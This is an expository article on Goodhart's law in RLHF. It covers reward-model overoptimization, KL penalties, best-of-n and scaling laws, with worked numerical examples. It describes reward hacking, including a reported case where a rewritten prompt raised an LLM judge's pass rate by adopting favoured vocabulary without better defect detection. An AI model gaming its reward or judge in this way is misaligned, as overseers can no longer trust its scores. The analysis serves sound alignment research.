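# Target properties and optimizer limits: how Goodhart resistance gets misattributed

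## Targets, optimizers and a small example in which the worse target looks better

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

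Goodhart's law comes up constantly in machine learning, because training a model means pushing some number up. For example, the developers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, want good answers but can't measure answer quality directly. So they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes the answers improve throughout, but sometimes they improve for a while and then get worse while the score keeps climbing.

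Which of these happens depends partly on how noisy the score is, what it leaves out, and how easily a system can raise it by a trick. It also depends on how strongly training optimizes the score, and by what method. Developers usually limit this optimization, and it is easy to attribute a good result obtained under those limits to the score alone. People make the opposite error when someone removes the limits, the answers get worse, and they blame only the score.

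The true goal, or true reward, is what the designer wants. The target, which much of the literature calls the proxy, is the measure optimized in its place. The optimizer is whatever searches for outputs that score high on the target, whether a training algorithm or a simple rule for choosing among drafts. An optimizer limit is anything that restricts how, or how far, the optimizer searches.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

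Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts the failures into four mechanisms, with height as a measure of basketball ability as its running example. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives small formal models of these mechanisms.

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the target equals the true goal plus random error, the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky, so their true value is predictably lower than their score. A random seven-footer in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best professional, who stood 6 feet 3 when Garrabrant wrote.
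- Extremal Goodhart appears when very high scores lie in a region where the familiar relation between target and goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart appears when someone raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal. Practising basketball will not make anybody taller. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the marks.
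- Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent, with goals of its own, who knows the measure and arranges to score well on it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

The post also suggests a remedy for each mechanism. Garrabrant recommends countering noise with a target that correlates more tightly with the goal. He recommends handling the extremal mechanism by taking an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads out of the region where the relation held. His advice on the causal mechanism amounts to using a different kind of optimizer, one that picks among existing options by their scores and does not intervene to raise those scores. For adversaries, he can offer little beyond keeping the measure secret. So when a designer claims to have dealt with Goodhart's law, we can't tell from the claim alone whether they improved the target or held back the optimizer.

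Noise is the mildest of the four. Garrabrant points out that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, because it also has the highest expected true value, even if that value is lower than the score. More optimization makes things worse only if something else is wrong or extreme errors are unusually common.

### What belongs to the target and what belongs to the optimizer

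Each mechanism corresponds roughly to a property of the target. Noise is random error in the score. Coverage is how much of the range of outputs the optimizer might reach was considered by the designers when they built or checked the target; gaps in coverage allow extremal failures. Causal anchoring is the degree to which raising the score requires achieving the true goal. Manipulability is how easily the optimized system can change the score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

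Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case of high manipulability in a production system. An automatic procedure rewrote the prompt of a language model that looked for defects, and a second language model judged the first model's rationales. One rewrite raised the rationales' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored favorably, but precision in identifying defects did not change.

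Poor coverage is harder to detect because reward models are usually tested for accuracy on a sample of ordinary answer pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between such accuracy and the performance of the model trained on the reward, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results. The location of the errors matters more than their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzed this for an idealized target that ranks every answer correctly except for one slice, whose order it reverses. When the reversed slice is among the best answers, performance can look acceptable under light optimization but collapses with further optimization. In that analysis, ranking the good answers accurately was enough to guide training effectively.

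Developers deliberately limit optimizers in a few ways. A KL penalty lowers the score more the further the model moves from the starting model, and a KL budget caps the total distance. Best-of-n draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that scores highest, so a small n limits the optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of the starting model's answers, as ranked by the target, rather than always taking the highest-ranked one. Early stopping ends training while the score is still rising.

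Other limits are unintentional. Training may be short because computing time is expensive, or the search may be too weak to find a way to exploit the target. Some limits are built into the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard training method in RLHF, limits how fast the model moves away from its own recent versions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that this limit also slows the drift away from the starting model, and that it appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons the experimenters did not know. Overoptimization is the stage at which the target's score still rises while the true reward falls.

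A limit also restricts only the quantity it applies to. Developers who improve a system by rewriting its prompt often cap the number of edits, but Wahi points out that one added line can change a model's behaviour much more than a long addition.

### Distance from the starting point

To compare limits one needs a scale. A policy, in this literature, is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer, and the base policy is the one from which optimization starts. The usual scale is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard formula, which for a policy π and a base policy π₀ reads

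D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

with the sum running over all answers x. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. To get a feel for it, suppose the optimizer moves all the probability onto a single answer. If the base policy already gave that answer 49% of the time, the move costs −ln 0.49, or 0.71 nats. If the base policy gave it 2% of the time, the cost is 3.91 nats.

A KL limit restricts how much new disagreement can arise between the target's score and the true reward. Wahi shows that if the target's error, its score minus the true reward, always lies within a band of width M, then moving d nats from the base policy can change the average error by at most M·√(d/2). This doesn't guarantee that the policy improves, or that a policy close to the base is safe. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, one of which the target overrates. One class of policies reaches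 0.280 nats from the base and moves away from the overrated output. Another reaches only 0.013 nats but moves towards it, and ends with the larger error.

With a KL penalty the best policy has an exact form, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives in a few lines. Write s(x) for the target's score of answer x and λ for the penalty coefficient, the rate at which the penalty makes distance costly. The optimizer looks for the probabilities π(x) that maximize

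Σ π(x) · s(x) − λ · D(π‖π₀),

subject to their adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero gives s(x) − λ·( ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1 ) + η = 0, where η is one constant shared by all answers. Solving for π(x) yields

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( s(x) / λ ).

Exponential tilting multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Real training only approximates this. Under exact tilting, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient, so a coefficient is meaningful only relative to the units of its target.

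### The true-reward curve

The true-reward curve shows how the true reward changes as the optimizer moves further from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the gold reward earned by the policy that maximizes the target within a KL budget K, as a function of K. In experiments, the gold reward is the score from a large reward model that stands in for the true reward. Researchers have measured many such curves, which typically rise more and more slowly, then either level off or turn down.

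For a given kind of optimizer, Goodhart resistance means how high the curve rises, how late it peaks and how little it falls afterwards. The target determines the shape of the curve, and a limit on distance determines how far along it the optimizer goes. An optimizer that stops early on a bad curve may reach a higher true reward than one that goes far past the peak of a better curve. A single measurement of true reward is not enough to distinguish these two situations.

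Four mistakes come from losing sight of this.

- Crediting the target with what a limit did. The optimizer stops on the rising part of the curve, and the developer reports that the target withstands optimization.
- Taking equal penalty coefficients for equal limits. Two targets get the same coefficient, the policies travel different distances, and the difference in results passes for a difference in quality.
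- Blaming the target when someone removed a limit. The true reward falls after the change, and the developer concludes that the target has gone bad, though its scores are what they were.
- Extending a result from one kind of optimizer to another. A curve measured with best-of-n, say, serves as evidence about a training run.

### Three answers and two targets

A small example from Gans, with one addition, produces all of them. A model can give three answers to a question, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The base policy gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02, so the average true value at the start is 0.743. Gans builds a flawed target, A, that weights true value at 60% and a spurious feature that people happened to like at 40%. The third answer has this feature in full. Under A, the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer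 narrowly gets the top score.

Gans uses the example to show the result of unrestrained optimization. As the coefficient shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the third answer and the true value falls to 0.4. The results at intermediate coefficients are more interesting, especially when compared with those for a second target. Suppose target B scores the same answers 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. B ranks them correctly, but its scores are close together.

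A routine check would not reveal a serious problem with A. In pairs of different answers sampled from the base policy, A gives the better answer the higher score about 92% of the time, because the third answer rarely appears. Its scores correlate with the true values at 0.88. B ranks every pair correctly and its correlation is above 0.99, so it is the better target, though the margin doesn't look dramatic.

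We now optimize each with a KL penalty at a coefficient of 1/10. Under A, the second answer scores 0.14 lower than the first, and the third scores 0.02 higher. Dividing these differences by the coefficient gives −1.4 and 0.2, and their exponentials are 0.247 and 1.221. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives the three answers weights of 0.490, 0.121 and 0.024, which sum to 0.635. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038, so the average true value is 0.824. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

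| Coefficient | Target | Probability of answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | KL divergence (nats) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base policy) | – | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.743 |
| 1/10 | A | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.195 | 0.824 |
| 1/10 | B | 0.617 | 0.374 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.783 |
| about 1/27 | B | 0.791 | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.195 | 0.837 |
| 1/100 | A | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.913 | 0.784 |
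| 1/100 | B | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.898 |
| 1/300 | A | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 3.510 | 0.429 |
| 1/300 | B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.713 | 0.900 |

A developer who tries both targets at a coefficient of 1/10 gets 0.824 with A and 0.783 with B, and so keeps A, even though A scores the worst of the three answers highest. But the same coefficient does not limit both policies equally. The policy trained on A has moved 0.195 nats from the base, and the policy trained on B only 0.034. Lowering B's coefficient to about 1/27 lets its policy move 0.195 nats too, and B then yields 0.837, more than A. At equal coefficients, A stays ahead for every value above about 1/37, so a developer could repeat the comparison at many settings and wrongly choose A each time.

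The cause is the spread of the scores. Across the base policy's answers, A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.070 and B's of 0.027. For mild tilts, the distance is roughly the variance of the scores divided by twice the square of the coefficient, so a target whose scores are 2.6 times as spread out moves the policy nearly seven times as far at the same coefficient. At 1/10, the approximation gives 0.25 and 0.036 nats, somewhat more than the exact distances. Multiplying B's scores by 2.7 and keeping the coefficient at 1/10 again gives 0.837, even though the ranking of the answers under B is unchanged.

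*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies their variance by c², and that it is common practice to normalize reward models for this reason. In the three-answer example, normalization makes the distances nearly equal. When B's scores are stretched to the same standard deviation as A's, a coefficient of 1/10 moves the policy 0.188 nats, to a true value of 0.835. The distances still differ because they depend on the shape of the scores as well as their spread. A more direct solution is to fix the distance and adjust the coefficient to reach it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions that developers often adjust the coefficient during training to hold the divergence near some chosen value. Using the same chosen value makes two runs comparable in a way that using the same coefficient does not.

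At every distance that both policies can reach, B's true-reward curve lies above A's. The gap is small near the start: at 0.034 nats, B's true reward is 0.783 and A's is 0.778. A's curve peaks at 0.862 after about 0.60 nats, which corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.035. At that distance, B's is at 0.892. A's curve then falls, passing its starting value of 0.743 at about 1.10 nats and ending at 0.4. B's curve never turns down. It ends at 0.713 nats because the first answer then has all the probability.

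The remaining rows for A are easy to misread in two opposite ways. Suppose the developer tests A at 1/10 and again at 1/100, which is ten times more aggressive. The true value is above its starting level both times, at 0.824 and 0.784, because the optimizer was limited. Concluding that A resists optimization would wrongly credit the target. At 1/100 the policy has already passed the peak, and the third answer's share has grown from 2% to 23%. The drop from 0.824 to 0.784 hints at this, but a developer who ran only the second test would see no warning. A's own average score gives no warning either, since it climbs from 0.552 at the start to 0.594 and then 0.625.

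Then somebody lowers the coefficient to 1/300, perhaps by accident, through a change of units or training software. A's average score rises to 0.639, its best yet, but the true value drops to 0.429. B at the old setting of 1/10 gives a true value of 0.783, so it seems better by 0.354. Nearly all of that difference comes from removing the limit on the optimizer, since the gap between the targets was only 0.013 at a matched distance of 0.195 nats. Anyone who decides that A has broken and goes back to B is therefore blaming the target for the effect of the missing limit.

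A is partly responsible for the collapse, since its flaw at the third answer is real and B gives 0.900 at 1/300. But the flaw was there from the beginning. The collapse shows that A's curve has a long way to fall, not that A was a poor choice at 1/10. At that setting A raised the true value by 0.081, and swapping it for B at the same distance would have added very little.

### The same targets with a different optimizer

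All the rows in the table come from exponential tilting, so none of them involves the fourth mistake. With best-of-n as the optimizer, the two targets compare differently again. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it makes no difference that B's scores are bunched together or that A's score for the third answer is only 0.02 higher than its score for the first.

| Number of answers drawn, n | True value with A | True value with B |
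|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.880 |
| 16 | 0.762 | 0.900 |
| 64 | 0.537 | 0.900 |

B is ahead as soon as there are two drafts to choose between. A developer who concluded from the runs at 1/10 that A was the better target, and then used A to pick among drafts, would have got worse results than with B, because those runs used a different kind of optimizer. Using the same n for both targets comes much closer to limiting the optimizer equally than using the same coefficient does. With four draws, the policy moves 0.473 nats under A and 0.466 under B. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the distance for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which does not depend on the target and is 0.636 nats for four draws. That formula overstates the distance for a model with only three possible answers, so Wahi treats it as an upper bound.

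Even at equal distance, the curves differ by optimizer. Under A, best-of-4 gives a true value of 0.844, while tilting to the same 0.473 nats gives 0.857. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so it ignores how slight the third answer's lead is, and from 19 draws onwards it does worse than no optimization. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of the base policy's answers, also ranked by A, gives 0.880, which is higher than tilting under A reaches at any coefficient. It can at most double the third answer's probability, from 2% to 4%. The flawed target can therefore look sound, mediocre or dangerous depending on the optimizer and how far it goes, so a description of the target's Goodhart resistance is incomplete unless it names the optimizer.

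Training methods such as PPO, which change the model itself, also typically go much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A target that held up under best-of-n may therefore have been tested on only the early part of the range that training will cover. Some findings do carry over between optimizers. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable gold reward grows with the amount of preference data in the same pattern for best-of-n and for tilting. This is a good reason to trust that pattern across those two optimizers, but it does not show that findings carry over in general. Both optimizers also worked on answers sampled from a fixed model, without training it.

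Wahi has a slightly larger example, computed the same way as the one above, that introduces a more accidental kind of limit. It has five outputs, and the true reward under the base policy is 0.3085. One target overrates two rare outputs, which the base policy produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Wahi runs three optimizers on this target. Tilting raises the true reward to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 when pushed further. Best-of-n raises it to about 0.680, but it falls towards 0.100 as the number of draws grows. The third optimizer, a stand-in for prompt rewriting, can shift the probabilities only in one fixed direction and by at most a fixed amount. It finishes with a true reward of 0.603.

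Someone who had tried only the third optimizer, the restricted search, would have seen the true reward almost double and might well have called the target safe. But that search was just unable to put all its probability on the rarest and most overrated output. Wahi then substitutes a target whose main error is on the most common output, which is worthless and which the base policy produces half the time. With the same budget, the restricted search now lowers the true reward to about 0.042, while the target's score is 0.870. Tilting and best-of-n also lower the true reward from the start with this target, so there is no safe early range that a limit on optimization could keep them in.

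Wahi also distinguishes between the policies a method could represent and those a particular run finds, which matters when search is weak. If one method's range contains another's, the broader method can represent every exploit the narrower one can. But a given run of the broader method, with a given amount of computing, can still miss an exploit that the narrower method finds quickly.

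## Reward-model size, preference data and the KL penalty

The three-answer example gives the true values, so we can compute its true-reward curves. For a real language model, we have to measure the curve, which takes many trustworthy judgements of answers at many points during optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found a way to avoid collecting so many judgements. They changed the target in some runs and the optimizer in others, which helps separate the effects of the two. Most later work on the subject builds on their experiment.

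### A reward model in the place of people

Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used scores from a gold reward model instead. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing. They trained the targets, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. They also trained two even smaller models but left them out because they did little better than chance.

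The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The researchers used two optimizers, best-of-n and PPO, and ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one set of runs about the penalty. The gold model then scored the resulting answers. The researchers shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, so a gold reward is a gain over that policy.

One example in the paper's appendix uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter reward model as the target. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 drafts, a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris scored highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring draft was a remark about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

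Results for single questions often jump about like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which also shows that it is the true reward only because the experiment defines it that way. The experiment can't detect any mismatch between the gold model's judgements and what people want. In a forum post about the results, Leo Gao (posting as leogao) said it was plausible that most of the difficulty of giving a system the right objective lies in that mismatch.

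### Two formulas for the curve

The researchers plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. They took the root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the curves well. For best-of-n,

R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

and for reinforcement learning with PPO,

R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d).

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down.

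Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but under the formula it is the distance at which the score peaks.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracketed term in the formula, α − β·ln d, equals β, so the height is β times the distance.

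| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at distance d | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/4β² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at d | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in both formulas. The best-of-n curve then peaks after 4 nats at a gold reward of 1, and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks after about 403 nats at a gold reward of about 5. The curves differ because β multiplies d² in the best-of-n formula and d·ln d in the reinforcement-learning formula, so you can't use a reward model's best-of-n coefficients to predict a training run.

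The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right near that point, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

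Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried the same formula on methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They replaced gold reward with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. The choice between the two therefore seems to be weak evidence about mechanisms.

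Rafailov and colleagues also found that three training objectives gave different curves on the same task. One of them, IPO, overoptimized less than the others, but it also tended to end closer to the base policy at the same penalty coefficient. Some of IPO's apparent robustness at equal coefficients may therefore come only from moving less far from the base policy.

### What changed with the reward model

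In experiments that fixed the policy and the number of preference comparisons, β fell smoothly under both optimizers as the reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. This is good evidence about the targets because each comparison between reward models used one kind of optimizer and covered whole curves, not single points.

Under best-of-n, α changed with the size of the reward model too, but under reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. Two teams studying the same reward models, one using only best-of-n and the other only reinforcement learning, would disagree about whether size affects α. The coefficients α and β therefore describe a target in combination with an optimizer, not the target alone.

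Because α is constant under reinforcement learning, the gold rewards from two reward models at distance d differ by the difference between their β coefficients times d·ln d. This factor is 0 at 1 nat of KL divergence, about 1.4 at 4 nats, 8 at 25 nats and 23 at 100 nats. The exact tie at 1 nat means little, since the formula is unreliable near the start. But if the formula is even roughly right further out, a run that stops early will give similar gold rewards with a good and a mediocre reward model, and the developer will learn almost nothing about which model is better.

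More preference data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000.

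In another test, the researchers kept the same reward model and replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy gained less because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. The test compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The researchers warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

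### The KL penalty as early stopping

The runs with a KL penalty changed only the optimizer and kept the target fixed. The policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the researchers tried several penalty coefficients. With a larger coefficient, the policy settled closer to the base policy. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same for every coefficient, including zero. Stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment would therefore have given the same gold reward as using a penalty.

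If that holds, a developer whose model keeps improving under a penalty has learned only that the stopping point was reasonable, not how the reward model behaves past that point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point on theoretical grounds, arguing that a smaller KL limit still leaves the optimizer maximizing a flawed score.

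At a given KL divergence, the runs with a KL penalty got a higher score from the target but not a higher gold reward. Anyone who could see only the target's score would have concluded that the penalty made training more efficient.

This puzzled a reader of the forum post, because two policies that the reward model scores differently must be different policies, yet the gold model gave them the same score. The reader added that the equivalence with early stopping should fail for a very good reward model, because raising its score would also raise the gold reward. The reply was only a guess that runs with a heavy penalty need many more steps to reach the same distance and that "those extra steps do something weird". When asked how far apart the penalized and early-stopped policies are, the researchers said they did not have the data.

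The researchers are also less sure of this result than of their others. They warn in the paper that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. In the forum replies, they said that the penalty had not behaved this way under some other settings, but that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments.

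The KL penalty helped in the InstructGPT experiments, but it may have done no more than early stopping would have. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings were best at a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. But changing the coefficient also changes how far the policy moves from its starting point, and the poor rating at 0 may only mean that training continued past the peak. Separating the two effects would require comparing the penalized policy with an unpenalized one stopped at the same distance.

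Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues made nearly that comparison for a different change to the optimizer in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In some runs, the KL penalty measured distance from the base policy throughout. In others, they periodically reset the reference point to a recent version of the policy.

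In theory, resetting should have the same effect as weakening the penalty, which moves the policy further along the same curve. Under exact tilting, i rounds at coefficient λ multiply the probability of an answer with score s by exp(i·s/λ), just as a single round at coefficient λ/i would.

At the same KL divergence from the base policy, gold scores were higher with resets than with any fixed KL coefficient that Ackermann and colleagues tried. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference in 78.1% of cases with resets and 62.2% without. Resets did not improve this rate for one of the four models, which reached 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

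Ackermann's team argues that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward model's score, where a small change to an answer changes the score a lot, and that long training between resets steers the policy towards flatter regions. They found that the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers improved late in each round, as the gradients shrank. Because the reward model was unchanged, the improvement came from the policy moving to answers on which the reward model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would probably have credited the target for the improvement. The team concedes that a reward model could also be wrong in flat regions, in which case their method might make things worse.

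The finding about early stopping therefore applies to one penalty in one setup, and some changes to an optimizer do more than set a stopping point. Both results came from holding the reward model fixed and comparing gold rewards at equal distance, which is necessary to support a claim about the optimizer.

### Why equal distance is not equal optimization

Comparisons at equal KL divergence work within one kind of optimizer, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* rejects the measure for comparing different kinds. Performance peaked and then declined over much larger KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. With best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, because the method searches only near the base policy. With reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence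 grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward model's score. If training gives the policy a new habit of phrasing that changes neither score, the KL divergence increases but the amount of optimization does not. Conversely, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

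Theory suggests that the gap between the two methods comes from PPO. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for long outputs in a simplified model, that best-of-n comes close to the best policy that reinforcement learning could reach within the same KL limit. An ideal reinforcement learner would then need about as much KL divergence as best-of-n to reach the same reward, and PPO's extra divergence would come from the way it searches. So when a reward model seems to last for many more nats under PPO, the reward model itself is not more robust.

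Even the best-of-n distances need some care, because the 2022 experiment computed them with the standard formula, which overstates the distance in the three-answer example. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula's error can grow without limit. In their simplest example, a model with two equally likely outputs, the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws, but the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when draws are very unlikely to repeat, which is typical of long answers but not of one-word replies.

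The OpenAI researchers also considered measuring optimization by the target's own score instead of KL divergence. By that measure, the two optimizers looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the target's score to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward later peaked higher. Measured by KL divergence, reinforcement learning mainly looks slow. Which optimizer seems to overoptimize a reward model less therefore depends partly on the measure used.

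### Noise and coverage in the coefficients

The researchers also tried to connect α and β with the kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant had described. They began with noise. Suppose the target's score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among answers with a given score, the expected gold reward then rises with the score at the rate

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

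If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of any rise in the score comes from gold reward and a quarter from noise. That proportion is the same at every score, so this kind of noise alone could not have made the measured curves turn down.

The researchers therefore attributed the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Under both optimizers, the target's score rose roughly in proportion to d, and they interpreted the amount by which α fell short of the slope of that rise as regressional error, the effect of noise. They attributed β mostly to extremal error, the effect of gaps in coverage. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length and continues to do so beyond the point where extra length helps. On this interpretation, β falls as reward models get larger because larger models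 handle unfamiliar answers better.

The division is attractive but rather loose. A commenter on the forum post doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, and the reply conceded that everything except the simple noise model is "a bit blurry". Interpreting α depends on the slope of the target's own score, for which the researchers never found a satisfactory formula. They also expected causal errors to look much like noise in these curves. For example, a reward model might favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then raise the score without making the answers more informative.

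Still, the division yields a prediction about replacing the target during training. Suppose developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a fresh reward model on new comparisons before each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)·(α − β·ln(d/k)), and all k stages together give

R = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

The fresh comparisons add β·d·ln k to the gold reward, and the α term contributes nothing to this gain. New data would therefore repair poor coverage but not change the effect of noise. The researchers did not test this, and the formula must fail once the stages become very short. Ackermann and colleagues used a different intervention, resetting the reference point of the penalty while keeping the old reward model. Both methods work in rounds and could raise the gold reward, but only collecting fresh comparisons improves the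 target.

### What a dataset and a KL budget allow

The 2022 experiment did not produce a clear rule for the effect of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked what the most gold reward is that any method could achieve with M comparisons.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards. For any policy that uses the M comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K nats on average, the expected gain in gold reward over the base policy is at most

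σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The first term in the minimum comes from the budget. For any positive t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than find the top response among the roughly 2pM that appear in the data and suit the prompt. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2·ln N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

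With p = 1, the bound takes these values for a small and a large dataset:

| KL budget | M = 600 | M = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 2.45σ | 2.45σ |
| 10 nats | 3.77σ | 4.47σ |
| 20 nats | 3.77σ | 5.16σ |

At 3 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with about 54 drafts, 500 times as much data does not raise the ceiling. The data become the tighter limit only above 7.1 nats for the small dataset and 13.3 nats for the large one. A developer who compares two reward models under a tight KL budget may therefore find them equally good, although one would support far more optimization.

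These figures are only ceilings, so equal figures don't imply equal results. A badly trained reward model can fall far short of its ceiling or even lower the gold reward. The bound never decreases as K grows, so it can't show where overoptimization begins.

A construction from the same paper shows that a tight budget can also hide a difference in actual gains. Comparing every pair takes about 600 comparisons to rank 34 responses and 300,000 to rank 774. Suppose the policy picks some of the ranked responses at random and returns the best of them. With a budget of 3 nats it can pick 20, and the expected gain is about 1.9σ with either dataset, because the best of 20 random responses is equally good on average in both. With a budget of 20 nats it can consider the whole ranking, and the gains are about 2.1σ and 3.2σ. A better selection rule could gain somewhat more than 1.9σ from the larger ranking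 at 3 nats, but never more than 2.45σ.

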